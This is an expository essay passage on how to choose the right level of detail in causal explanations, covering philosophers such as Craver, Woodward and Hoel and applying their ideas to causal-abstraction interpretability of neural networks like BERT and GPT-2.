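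The hard part is deciding which processes belong together. According to a review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens calls a model cohesive if the processes that would make it true are all neighbours in a space of causally similar processes. He uses fundamental physics to determine which are neighbours. The reviewers object that he gives no way to measure generality, cohesion or accuracy, although his procedure requires balancing all three. They add, somewhat playfully, that a rival theory of explanation might be much more general than his and only slightly less accurate, which would make it better by his own standard.

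Hall considers it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect physics to supply the similarities. He suggests grouping processes in whatever way best organises our causal knowledge, and compares this to arranging a sequence of numbers that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. If we write it in rows of four, the columns are the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes. We then understand the sequence without any new information about it. By this standard, disc kettles belong together if generalisations about discs help explain many kettles. This test seems more workable than one based on physics, but it makes the grouping depend partly on people's needs again, which the procedure was supposed to avoid.

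Hall also argues that the procedure can let in a factor that doesn't explain the event. In his example, one neuron makes a target neuron fire, and a backup neuron would have made it fire if the first had failed. The backup considerably affects how the target fires, but not whether it fires. Yet the statement that the backup was active, together with the wiring and the laws, entails that the target fires, and the entailment fails without that statement. The backup therefore seems to pass the official test for relevance. Hall thinks a good theory of which processes are similar could exclude the backup, because the real cause acts through an ordinary chain of firings and the backup doesn't.

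Ecologists use one pair of equations for many predators and their prey, from lions and zebras to spiders and flies. The physical processes have little in common, so Strevens has to count the equations' explanation as shallow unless it takes the underlying mechanisms for granted. Another objection, from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, is that the scientists who use the equations don't seem to regard them as deficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless finds some merit in Strevens's demand, since one naturally wants to know why very different systems behave alike.

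### More relevant details

Mechanists hold that many explanations describe how a system's parts produce its behaviour. Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, criticised a famous model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch" because it included channels that open and close in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular machinery that opens them. Critics took him to mean that more detail always makes an explanation better.

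In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan replied that more *relevant* details are better. Of two models of the same mechanism, the one with more relevant details explains more, other things being equal. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast we want to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that a complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that people have good practical reasons to leave things out.

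The question of why the kettle switched off this morning is easy to confuse with the question of how it switches itself off when the water boils. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate the difference with Anna, who heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The law that relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature helps explain why the balloon popped. But it can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Likewise, "the water boiled" is a good answer to the first question about the kettle. For the second, the two-variable model only restates the fact to be explained, and a mechanist would insist on D or some other part of the mechanism. A model can explain without describing the whole mechanism, but it must reveal something about it.

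Craver's test for whether a part is relevant uses two interventions. The first changes the part to see whether the behaviour of the whole changes. If we clamp the disc so that it can't flip, the kettle keeps boiling. The second starts the behaviour of the whole to see whether the part changes. If we boil the water, the disc flips. The disc therefore passes both halves of the test, but the light that shows the kettle is on passes only the second. The light goes out when the power does, but removing the bulb doesn't stop the kettle from switching off.

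This is different from wanting every detail. Moving one atom in the disc doesn't change whether the kettle switches off, so the atom's position is irrelevant to that contrast. Within limits, the exact mix of metals may be irrelevant too. But the metals and the width of the steam tube become relevant if we ask why the kettle switches off five seconds after the water boils rather than thirty. In practice, Craver and Sober could often accept the same short model, but Craver would think that leaving out a relevant detail made the explanation less complete, while Sober would see only a preference for less detail.

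### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no working rule for picking the right parts or the right level. The example is a neuron that releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. In the textbook explanation, channels in the membrane open, charged particles rush in, and a change in voltage travels along the cell until it triggers the release. But one can also describe the neuron in three bad ways that still mention organised parts and how they change:

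- The first cites a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the incoming signal but has no effect on the release.
- The second cuts the neuron into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- The third describes the movements of all the atoms.

A good theory of causation can rule out the vibration. The four chunks are harder to rule out because each "quarter-neuron" passes Craver's test. Changing one can change whether the neuron releases its signal, and sending a signal to the neuron changes the state of each quarter. The lower half of a kettle, which contains the disc and the switch, also passes. Jamming something in it may stop the kettle from switching off, and boiling the water changes the state of that half. The test therefore supports keeping D but doesn't show that D is a better variable than "the state of the lower half".

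Franklin-Hall also considers Craver's other requirements for good parts. Scientists should be able to detect the parts with several kinds of instrument and use them to change other things, and the parts should exist outside contrived laboratory conditions and have stable properties. Quarter-neurons easily meet the first three requirements. Stability is a more promising way to exclude them, but choosing the most stable parts would lead us to the basic particles of physics. If a part's properties only have to be as stable as the behaviour they explain, quarter-neurons meet this requirement too. One could simply accept the parts that scientists use, but this would describe their practice without explaining what makes it good.

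Many mechanists advise describing a system one level below the behaviour to be explained. For the kettle, this would mean describing the disc and the switch but not the atoms in the disc. The advice depends on knowing which parts make up the next level, so it can't be used to find them. It also faces what Franklin-Hall calls the stop problem. If describing the parts of the kettle improves the explanation, it is hard to see why describing the parts of the disc wouldn't improve it further.

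Craver and Kaplan's appeal to relevance gets us only part of the way. The position of one atom may not matter, but the forces between the atoms determine how much each metal expands. If we changed those forces enough, the disc would no longer flip, so they seem relevant too. If relevant details always improve an explanation, there is then no point above physics at which the improvement stops, and the only reasons to stop are practical. (Another suggestion is that a cause should have just enough detail for its effect, which Franklin-Hall disputes separately.)

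The charge is that the mechanists' account is unfinished, not that they are wrong to look for causes inside a system. Craver seems to partly agree. Seven years later, Siegel and Craver still listed the appropriate level of explanation as a question that needed more work.

### Depth as abstraction

*Explanatory Depth* (Weslake 2010) defends a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion. Suppose a gas expands into a larger container at a constant temperature, and we want to explain its new pressure. We could follow each of about 10²³ molecules or use the gas law. Weslake points out that the laws governing the molecules, like the gas law, can tell us what the pressure would have been at a different temperature, if we apply them to different starting positions. He therefore rejects a common defence of the gas law, that it supplies information the molecular story lacks.

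Weslake argues that the gas-law explanation is better because it applies to more possible systems. An explanation includes starting conditions as well as laws, and a complete list of molecular positions fits only one kind of system. The molecular explanation is therefore less general, even though the laws of physics are more general than the gas law. Weslake calls the generality of a whole explanation "abstraction" and treats it as one dimension of explanatory depth. Another is invariance, which here means how many questions we can use an explanation to answer about what would happen if things changed.

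The two can pull in opposite directions, as they do for the kettle.

| Explanation of why the power went off | Kettles it covers | What happens if the disc jams? |
|---|---|---|
| Every particle in the kettle | Exact copies of this one | Gives an answer |
| Boiling makes the disc flip, which opens the switch | All kettles with such a disc | Gives an answer |
| Boiling turns off the power | These and kettles with other sensors | Gives no answer |

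Removing D therefore makes the explanation deeper in one respect and shallower in another. Putnam thought that for some of the things we want to explain, the more abstract explanation is always better. Weslake sees no reason to believe this and suggests that scientists in different fields weigh the two kinds of depth differently. He gives no rule for weighing one against the other, so someone who repairs kettles can reasonably keep D while someone who designs kitchen wiring leaves it out.

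As with cohesion, there has to be some limit on how an explanation can gain generality. Otherwise, one could combine the laws of planetary motion with the gas law and claim that the result explains more than either. Weslake excludes such combinations because the part about gases is redundant when we explain the planets. A list of every molecular arrangement that would produce the observed pressure is harder to exclude, since nothing in it is obviously redundant. He replies that the gas law would hold whether molecules obeyed Newton's laws or quantum mechanics, so it also covers physically impossible systems. Where a law and a list cover the same systems, he accepts that they explain equally well and that we prefer the law for other reasons.

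Abstraction also can't rank every pair of models. Weslake doubts that anyone can measure it, because most explanations fit infinitely many possible systems. He compares two explanations only when one covers all of the other's cases and more. The model in which boiling turns off the power is more abstract than the one that adds D. But a model that keeps D and drops the boiling also covers a disc heated with a hair dryer, while the boiling model covers kettles without discs. Neither covers all of the other's cases, so abstraction gives no reason to prefer either.

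## Matching the detail of a cause to its effect

Counting the systems an explanation covers leaves many pairs of models unranked. Proportionality is a different standard, under which the description of a cause should have just enough detail to account for a particular effect.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. As Woodward explains in *Proportionality* (2021), explaining the peck with "because it was scarlet" is too specific, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since she ignores blue and green. "Because it was red" has the right amount of detail.

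Yablo defends the ordinary view that mental states cause behaviour. One objection is that if a state of someone's brain is enough to make them wince, their pain may seem not to cause the wince. Yablo answers that they would still have winced if a slightly different brain state had produced the same pain, so the pain matches the effect better than the exact brain state does.

Yablo makes this precise in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One possible cause, x, screens off another, y, if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. "Red" screens off "scarlet", because Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. A proportional cause must not be screened off by any less specific version of itself, which rules out "scarlet". It must also screen off every more specific version of itself, which rules out "coloured", because Sophie would not have pecked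 at a coloured target that wasn't red.

These tests compare only more and less specific descriptions of the same thing. If any candidate cause could eliminate any other, hardly any would survive. Yablo calculates that with five candidates and even odds on each comparison, there is a 98 per cent chance that all of them would be eliminated. In a neural network, a rule that allowed such comparisons would always select the last layer, because its activations screen off those of every earlier layer. Proportionality can therefore help decide how to describe what a layer contains, but not which layer to look at.

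### When finer differences stop mattering

James Woodward restates proportionality in terms of interventions. A causal claim can be wrong because it describes a dependence that doesn't exist, as "any coloured target makes Sophie peck" does. A true claim can still leave out a dependence, as "scarlet makes her peck" leaves out what she does when she sees crimson. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) recommends that we choose, among true claims about the same effect, the ones that more fully show what the effect depends on, other things being equal.

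This leaves open when a coarse variable is good enough, and Woodward's answer is conditional irrelevance. Let X be the coarse variable, Z a finer one and E the effect. Z is irrelevant to E conditional on X if

E( X set to x, Z set to z ) = E( X set to x, Z set to z′ )

for every value x and for all values z and z′ that are compatible with it. Both X and Z must also make a difference to E when considered separately. The exact shade of a target, for example, makes a difference to whether Sophie pecks, but none once we know whether the target is red. The causal partition is the coarsest variable that passes this test.

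Whether conditional irrelevance holds depends on how the world happens to be. Woodward borrows an example from the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that engineers can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. If every small difference between quarks affected how the bulldozer moved, nobody could build a usable model of it. Woodward accepts that the condition rarely holds perfectly. For example, the behaviour of a gas depends on its temperature and pressure for almost all arrangements of its molecules, but not for every one.

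The same-or-different network has a hidden state small enough to check completely. The table shows the network's output for each state of the two units behind B1.

| State of the two units | Answer if the second pair matches | Answer if the second pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | yes | no |
| 1,0 | no | yes |
| 0,1 | no | yes |
| 1,1 (no input produces it) | no | yes |

Let X be B1, which is either "same" or "different", and let Z be the exact state of the units. If B1 is "different", changing the units from 1,0 to 0,1 never changes the answer, so the exact state is conditionally irrelevant.

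The last row shows how this test can improve a reading rule. The original rule had to leave 1,1 without a value. If we read B1 as "same" only when both units are 0, the condition holds for all four states. Whether it holds depends on the chosen effect. When the second pair matches, the network's numerical output is higher for 1,1 than for 1,0, so someone who wants to predict that number can't merge those two states.

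### True causes with the wrong amount of detail

Shapiro and Sober (2012), in *Against Proportionality*, object that a cause need not be proportionate to its effect. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X was 3, it would be strange to deny that this caused Y to be 6. Likewise, the state 1,0 can cause the network to answer "no", even though 0,1 would have had the same effect.

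Woodward agrees and treats proportionality as a matter of degree that makes some true causal claims more informative than others. *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events* (Touborg, 2022) proposes keeping the stricter view but requiring a cause to be proportional only relative to a particular set of events. Others, such as Thomas Bontly, think the preference for "red" reflects how people use language and has little to do with causation.

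The objection does little to weaken proportionality as a way to choose between models of a network, because the versions of B1 with two and three values are both true and a researcher only wants to know which is better. Woodward's concession in response matters more. He had required different values of a cause to go with different values of the effect, which would count against a three-valued B1, but he dropped this requirement because of examples like Shapiro and Sober's. In his newer account, a variable that lists every shade, together with a rule for which shades make Sophie peck, is as good as "red". Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, isn't entirely convinced that the example justifies giving up the preference for "red".

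Proportionality, as Woodward now understands it, permits a coarse variable but doesn't require one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use proportionality to argue against the identity model, which takes the whole network as its own explanation. Woodward avoids a similar problem in physics by comparing only explanations that people can produce. Nobody can derive share prices from particle physics, so there is no explanation at that level to compare with an economist's. But anyone with a network's weights already has the fully detailed model and can run it.

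If conditional irrelevance holds only approximately, the identity model even does better than a coarser model, since it includes the small dependencies that the coarser model leaves out. Woodward allows that including more factors has drawbacks, which may outweigh the benefit. That is reasonable, but the case against the identity model then rests on those drawbacks, which proportionality does not measure.

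Kinney and Lombrozo make a related criticism in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. They point out that proportionality counts against lossy compression, which gives up some information about the effect to get a simpler model. They add that Woodward says much less about causes that only change the probability of an effect. Both limitations are serious here because useful models of trained networks are nearly always lossy, and language models produce probabilities.

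### Choosing variables to suit the rule

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality favours higher levels only if someone has already excluded awkward variables. If the alternative to scarlet is "any other colour", "red" is more proportional than "scarlet", because Sophie also pecks at crimson. But if the variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, it matches the effect as well as "red or not red" does, because she pecks at scarlet and not at cyan.

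One can do this for any event by pairing the exact state that occurred with another exact state that would have changed the outcome. In the same-or-different network, the variable could have the values "1,0" and "0,0". This variable is much too specific, but its two values correspond to different answers when the second pair matches.

One remedy is to require variables that cover all the possibilities. Woodward's newer rule in effect does this, so it excludes the scarlet-or-cyan variable, which omits what Sophie does when she sees any other colour. Franklin-Hall anticipates this remedy and argues that it leads to explanations so abstract that they suffer from "explanatory hypoxia". Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone gives her food, tickles her chin or stimulates her cerebellum. A variable that is true if any of these things happens, or if the target is red, covers more possibilities than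 "red" does, so the remedy would favour it. By the same reasoning, an ecologist should explain a shortage of rabbits by "foxes, a flood, hunters, rabbit flu or an earthquake" rather than by a rise in the number of foxes.

Preferring causes that work under a wide range of conditions doesn't help. A red target makes Sophie peck only if there is enough light, but we can add the light to the variable, along with the conditions for tickling, food and everything else. The variable then covers every complete situation in which Sophie pecks, so its link to pecking holds under any conditions. In the same-or-different network, the same procedure would combine all the states that lead to "no" and produce V, which holds only the final answer.

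Woodward replies that lumping colour and tickling into one variable leaves out what happens when only one of them changes. An experimenter can change the colour of the target without tickling Sophie, or blindfold her and find that tickling still works. Colour and tickling are distinct variables because every combination of their values is possible. Avoiding the same omission is a good reason to keep B1 and B2 separate instead of replacing them with V.

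Blanchard gives another reason, which is that an explanation should identify which interventions would have changed the outcome. "Red" points to the colour of the target, whereas the lumped variable doesn't show which of the many possible causes was at work. Blanchard also notes that very general answers seem bad mainly when we explain a single event. If someone asks why pigeons peck, a list of all the causes is a good answer. We usually use models of a network to answer general questions like this, so they can include many causes as long as they keep distinct causes separate.

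These replies work well once we have a list of distinct variables, but they don't provide one. In a layer with two units, h1 and h2, every combination of the units' values is possible, and so is every combination of their sum and difference. Both pairs of variables therefore pass Woodward's test, as would the coordinates of many other alignment maps.

Franklin-Hall is therefore right that something else has to limit the choice of variables. One proposal is to allow only variables that represent natural properties, but it is unclear how to recognise these properties except by looking at which variables scientists use. John Campbell proposes preferring variables that people can already manipulate, but this excludes very little in a neural network, where researchers can set any activation. Fixing a class of alignment maps in advance is a more practical limit, though the choice of class needs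 its own justification.

### Eggs, vodka and oil

Weatherson (2012), in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, describes the same difficulty without relying on interventions. Sam is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs bought at midday. "Sam ate raw eggs" seems a better explanation than either the more detailed "Sam ate raw eggs that were bought at midday" or the less detailed "Sam ate raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka". The Goldilocks problem is to say why the explanation with the middle level of detail is best.

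Under one natural rule, a less specific explanation is better if the outcome would still have happened had it been true and the more specific one false. This correctly removes the time of purchase, since eggs bought at three o'clock would have been just as bad. But it also replaces "Sam ate eggs" with "Sam consumed eggs or vodka", because if the second had been true without the first, Sam would have drunk the vodka and vomited anyway. Yablo's screening off is almost the same rule, so it needs some restriction on what counts as a less specific version of a cause.

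Strevens's cohesion requirement would exclude "eggs or vodka" because the two make people sick in physically different ways. Weatherson thinks this excludes too much, and gives the example of oil companies bidding for the right to drill in parts of the Gulf of Mexico. Companies that already drilled next door made large profits on average, while the others roughly broke even.

Economists explain this with a game between two bidders. One knows the site is worth x, an amount between 0 and 1, and the other considers every value in that range equally likely. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the informed bidder offers x/2 and the other offers a random amount between 0 and 1/2. The informed bidder wins with probability x and gains x/2 when it does, so its expected profit is x²/2. The uninformed bidder's expected profit is zero.

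This seems a good explanation, although companies may reach the equilibrium in different ways. Some may reason their way to it, some may fear that rivals will learn their plans, and others may survive only because they happen to bid this way. These processes have little in common physically. Weatherson suggests that they need to belong together in economic terms, not physical ones, but admits that nobody has explained what this means.

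The example is a reason not to split a variable in a model of a network just because different heads or neurons compute it on different inputs. If those mechanisms have the same effect on the answer, one variable may be enough. But if the question is how the network computes the variable, the model also has to account for the differences between them.

### Trying to calculate the best level

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed a way to calculate which level of detail is best. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2016), he argues that a coarse model can be more informative than a fully detailed one, a result called causal emergence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is sceptical, summarises the claim in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* as the view that large-scale systems can contain causal information not reducible to information about their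 parts.

Hoel's measure is effective information. As *A Primer on Causal Emergence* explains, we set the cause to each of its possible states equally often and measure how much the effect then reveals about the cause. For a system with n states, this is

EI = H( average of the n effects ) − average of H( effect of each state ).

H is entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty in a probability distribution. The first term is large if different states lead to different outcomes. The second is large if the outcome is hard to predict even when we know the state.

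Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C, it moves to one of those three at random, and from D it stays at D. If we set it to each state equally often, all four are equally likely at the next step, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. The next step has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, after A, B or C, and zero after D, so the average over the four starting states is about 1.189 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.189, or about 0.81 bits.

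If we merge A, B and C into one state, the system has two states and always stays in its current one. When we set it to each state equally often, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit, and the current state fully determines it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, so the coarser model is better by about 0.19 bits on Hoel's measure.

Merging states removes noise, but merging too many removes useful differences. If all four states became one, the effective information would fall to zero. The measure therefore looks like the answer to the Goldilocks problem, but it can only score a grouping that somebody has already proposed. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the field, lists this as a limitation and describes a rival measure by Fernando Rosas and colleagues that needs no grouping.

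### Where the extra information comes from

The gain of 0.19 bits comes entirely from a change in the interventions. We set the system to D a quarter of the time in the four-state model but half of the time in the two-state model, because each model's states get equal shares of the interventions.

| How often we set the system to D | Four-state model | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
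| Half of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the same interventions, the two models are equally informative. This is an instance of a general result in information theory that grouping states can't add information if their probabilities stay the same. The coarse model appears more informative only if we compare the second row of its column with the first row of the other model's column.

In a blog post about the newer version of the theory, Hoel defends the comparison by describing large-scale states as encodings that add error correction, much as a phone encodes a call so that it survives a noisy line. Choosing which states to use would then be part of the benefit of the coarser level. But someone with the four-state model can choose in the same way, by setting the system only to A and D, half of the time each, which also gives 1 bit. The grouping helps us notice a good set of interventions,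 but it doesn't make anything possible that the detailed model rules out.

*Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns what we can learn about a system and not what causes are at work in it. That may be enough for interpretability, since a researcher who wants a readable model of a network doesn't need new causes at the higher level.

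In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) raise two objections that matter more here. One is that Hoel's coarse variables make interventions ambiguous. Suppose we change the four-state system so that A and B each lead to A or B with equal probability, C leads to D 30 per cent of the time and otherwise to A or B with equal probability, and D still leads to itself. The full model has 0.69 bits of effective information. Merging only A and B, which have the same effects, also gives 0.69 bits, but merging A, B and C gives 0.76.

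So the measure favours a group whose members have different effects. If we set the system to that group by choosing A, it never goes to D at the next step, but if we choose C, it goes to D 30 per cent of the time. The group has the same fault as total cholesterol and violates conditional irrelevance.

Their other objection is that the result depends on the order of the simplifications. Suppose we want a model of two steps that leaves out the moment in between. If we work out both steps in the full model and then merge A, B and C, the average chance of reaching D from the group is 10 per cent. If we merge first, the chance is 10 per cent at each step, so after two steps it is 19 per cent. With a sound grouping, dropping a layer of a network before merging its other units should give the same model as dropping it afterwards.

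### Effective information in neural networks

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) applied the measure to the connections between layers. They injected noise into one layer and measured how much information about it reached the next. They also separated sensitivity (how strongly the next layer responds to changes) from degeneracy (how much different causes lead to the same effect). They plotted each layer by these two quantities to track how its connections changed during training.

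This describes how the layers of a network develop. Choosing between two high-level models of the finished network is a different task, and it would require calculating effective information for each model's variables. Real-valued activations make this harder. There is no uniform distribution over all real numbers, so someone has to choose a range. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) assumes that every input lies between −L and L, treats the output as noisy, and estimates the amount of noise from the network's prediction errors.

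The choice of range can affect the comparison. If a model has one input, its output is proportional to that input, and the noise is small, doubling L adds about one bit. If the model has ten independent pairs of inputs and outputs like this, doubling L adds about ten bits. A wider range therefore favours the model with more variables, unless we correct for the number of variables. A wider range can also include activations that the network never produces, and its behaviour there may tell us little about how it normally works.

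Hoel's revision, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), tries to remove some of this dependence by using a definition of causation meant to hold under different background assumptions. It also treats a system as a set of levels that may each contribute to how the system works, and no longer searches for a single best level. The theory assigns these contributions by following a path from one level to another. A system with contributions from many levels has high "emergent complexity".

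A picture of a neural network in which several levels of detail contribute is more believable than one in which a single level contributes everything. But it is less helpful to someone who has to choose one model. The contributions also come from a path through successive groupings, and two models may not lie on the same path. For example, the usual same-or-different circuit and the one with a three-valued B1 and no B2 do not.

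### Comparing two models of the same network

The standards in this debate give different rankings even for the small same-or-different network. In the table, the effect is always the network's answer, and effective information uses equally likely states. For the two versions of B1, the second pair always matches.

| Models to compare | Screening off | Woodward's rule | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
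| B1 with two values, or with three | Two values | Tie | Two values (1 bit against 0.92) |
| B1 and B2, or only V | V | B1 and B2 | Tie at 1 bit |

The small advantage of the two-valued B1 in the last column again depends on the uniform distribution. On the sixteen real inputs, the first pair matches half the time, and each kind of mismatch occurs a quarter of the time. With these frequencies, the three-valued version also carries 1 bit.

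Someone has to choose the effect before any of these standards can rank two models. Screening off also requires two descriptions of the same part of the network, one more specific than the other. Woodward's rule requires a list of variables that can change independently, so it depends on the alignment. Effective information requires a grouping and a choice of how often to set each state. For real-valued activations, it also requires a range and a noise level.

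For two models with the same alignment, conditional irrelevance is the most useful of these tests, because a failure identifies the states that a researcher should not have merged. Effective information can be a helpful second measure if it is calculated with the same distribution of interventions for both models, preferably one based on real inputs. Merging states then can't raise the score, so the drop in score shows how much information the coarser model loses, though not whether the simpler model is worth that loss.

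## Trading accuracy against how much the model claims

Suppose the best model researchers can find correctly predicts the network's output after 70 per cent of interchange interventions. The model may be right apart from some exceptions, or it may describe steps that never occur in the network and still predict the right output much of the time.

How much evidence an IIA score provides depends on how well a useless alignment would do. In the same-or-different task, a part of the network with no effect on the answer has an IIA of 50 per cent, so 70 per cent is weak evidence. But suppose a network adds three whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the model has a variable for the first number. A part with no effect then agrees with the model only when base and source have the same first number, which happens 10 per cent of the time, so a score of 70 per cent is unlikely to be an accident.

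It also matters which swaps fail. Suppose a model is right about every swap among 84 per cent of the inputs and wrong about every swap that involves any other input. Its IIA is about 70 per cent, but it is a perfect model of most inputs. If every swap instead has a 30 per cent chance of failing, whatever the inputs, the IIA is also about 70 per cent, but the model isn't perfect for any sizeable group. In the first case, researchers can make the model more accurate by claiming only that it describes the inputs where it works.

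### Searching for a perfect subset

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tried this on BERT, an early language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their causal model has one intermediate variable, which records which of two words is more general. "She has a pug" implies "she has a dog", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. They took about 2,700 examples and swapped one activation vector between every pair, making roughly 7 million swaps. They then looked for subsets of examples in which every swap had the result the causal model predicted.

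The subsets contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Chance can't explain subsets this large, because if the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would have been less than one in a hundred million. The largest subset used only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data, so its examples had something in common, but it contained less than 4 per cent of all the examples.

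In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) drew a graph with 1,000 examples as its nodes and linked two examples if swaps between them worked in both directions. A perfect subset is then a clique, a set of nodes all linked to one another. At least one swap in the clique also had to change the model's predicted answer. On a harder inference task, the cliques were much larger for a BERT network that got 88 per cent of answers right than for an older type of network that got 46 per cent. The paper applies its conclusions only to the inputs in the clique.

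A weakness of this method is that one failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same clique. Suppose a model is right about 99 per cent of the swaps among 1,000 inputs and the failures are scattered at random. Even a complete search would then be very unlikely to find a clique of more than about 230 inputs, so a nearly perfect model would seem to cover less than a quarter of the inputs. A complete search is also impractical for large graphs, and the shortcuts researchers use may miss the largest clique.

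### A network halfway through a sum

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) call the clique method "too rigid" and propose a less strict one. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 small (trained it further on a narrow task) until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, a task with 1,000 possible sums. They then wrote down seven candidate models, each with one intermediate variable, P. The last column of the table gives each model's prediction when the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and P takes its value from 4 + 5 + 6.

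| Stage of the sum | What P holds | Rule for the answer | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing summed | X, Y or Z (three models) | P plus the other two numbers | 9 in each case |
| Two numbers summed | X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z (three models) | P plus the remaining number | 12 in each case |
| All summed | X + Y + Z | P | 15 |

For each model, DAS searched each of the network's 12 layers for a subspace that plays the role of P. The results were similar for subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

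Up to layer 4, the models for X, Y and Z were accurate, so the three numbers were still separate. At layer 11, only the model for the complete sum was accurate. Between these layers, accuracy changed gradually, and every model except the one for the complete sum was only partly right. The models for X + Y and for Z did best there, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

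If a layer holds X and Y separately, swapping both has the same effect as swapping their sum, so a good fit for X + Y doesn't by itself show that the network has added them. The evidence for addition is that X + Y still fits in layers where X alone no longer does. The model for the complete sum fits perfectly in every layer, like the earlier variable V that held only the final answer. Pîslar and colleagues treat this complete-sum model as the trivial model.

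The conclusion that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the average scores. A layer that held a mixture of separate numbers and partial sums for every input could produce the same averages. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at which swaps fail.

### Combining several models

If the network treats some inputs differently from others, a combined model can describe it better than any single model. A combined model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different causal model for each. The variables of the models not in use are not assigned values. In an example from the paper, the network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is 4, 5 or 6, and follows the trivial model if X is greater than 6.

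Pîslar and colleagues define a combined model's strength as the share of inputs that it doesn't leave to the trivial model:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model ÷ all inputs).

The model in the example has a strength of 60 per cent, because X is 6 or less in 600 of the 1,000 sums. Using the trivial model for every input gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while using one of the other models throughout gives full strength but usually lower faithfulness.

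To find a good division, the researchers choose a minimum IIA, called the threshold, and draw a graph of the inputs for each causal model. A link between two inputs has a weight of 1 if swaps work in both directions, 0.5 if they work in one direction, and 0 if neither works. The IIA of a group is the average weight over all pairs of inputs in it. The inputs are then assigned as follows:

1. For each causal model, rank the unassigned inputs by how well their swaps work under that model.
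2. Go down the ranking and add inputs to a group as long as the group's IIA stays at or above the threshold.
3. Keep the largest group that any model produces, and assign those inputs to that model.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs, and leave whatever no model can handle to the trivial model.

One example has six inputs, a to f, and two models, one for X + Y and one for X. Under the X + Y model, all swaps among a, b, c and d work, except that the swap between c and d works in only one direction, and no swap with e or f works. Under the X model, only the swaps between e and f work.

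With a threshold of 0.9, the X + Y group starts with a, b and c, whose average is 1. Adding d lowers the average to 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92, which is still above the threshold. Adding e would lower it to 0.55, so e stays out. The X model's best group is e and f. The X + Y group is larger, so the procedure assigns it first, then gives e and f to the X model.

| Threshold | Inputs for X + Y | Inputs for X | Left to the trivial model | Strength |
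|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | a, b, c, d | e, f | none | 100% |
| 1 | a, b, c | e, f | d | 83% |

A higher threshold makes the model more accurate but leaves one input unexplained. At either threshold, the X + Y model covers at most four of the six inputs by itself.

### How much the combinations covered

For the adding network, Pîslar and colleagues applied the method to layer 7, in the middle of the transition, with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At high thresholds, combinations such as Z with Y + Z covered more inputs than either model alone, and the combination of all the models covered the most. At 0.8, the single models covered as many inputs as the combinations.

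They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 fine-tuned on Boolean formulas. Each formula applies "not" or nothing to X, does the same to Y, joins the results with "and" or "or", and then applies "not" or nothing to the whole. There are 64 formulas. In layer 10, single models covered at most half of the inputs at full faithfulness. Combining a model that has a variable for X with one that has a variable for X after its own operator raised coverage to 75 per cent. The best reported combination covered 88 per cent, although each of its two models covered less than half. One has a variable for X's operator, and the other has a variable for X after both that operator and the outer one. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every single and combined model covered all the inputs.

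A combination of models must do at least as well as any one of them, because the procedure starts with the largest group that a single model can cover and then only adds to it. Therefore, only the size of the improvement is evidence about the network.

The Boolean percentages are also easier to reach than they seem. In 32 of the 64 formulas, Y's side alone determines the answer, for example when it is false and the connecting word is "and". For these formulas, a model with a variable for X therefore predicts that no swap will change the answer. A part of the network with no effect on the answer would pass all these tests and cover 50 per cent of the inputs at full faithfulness.

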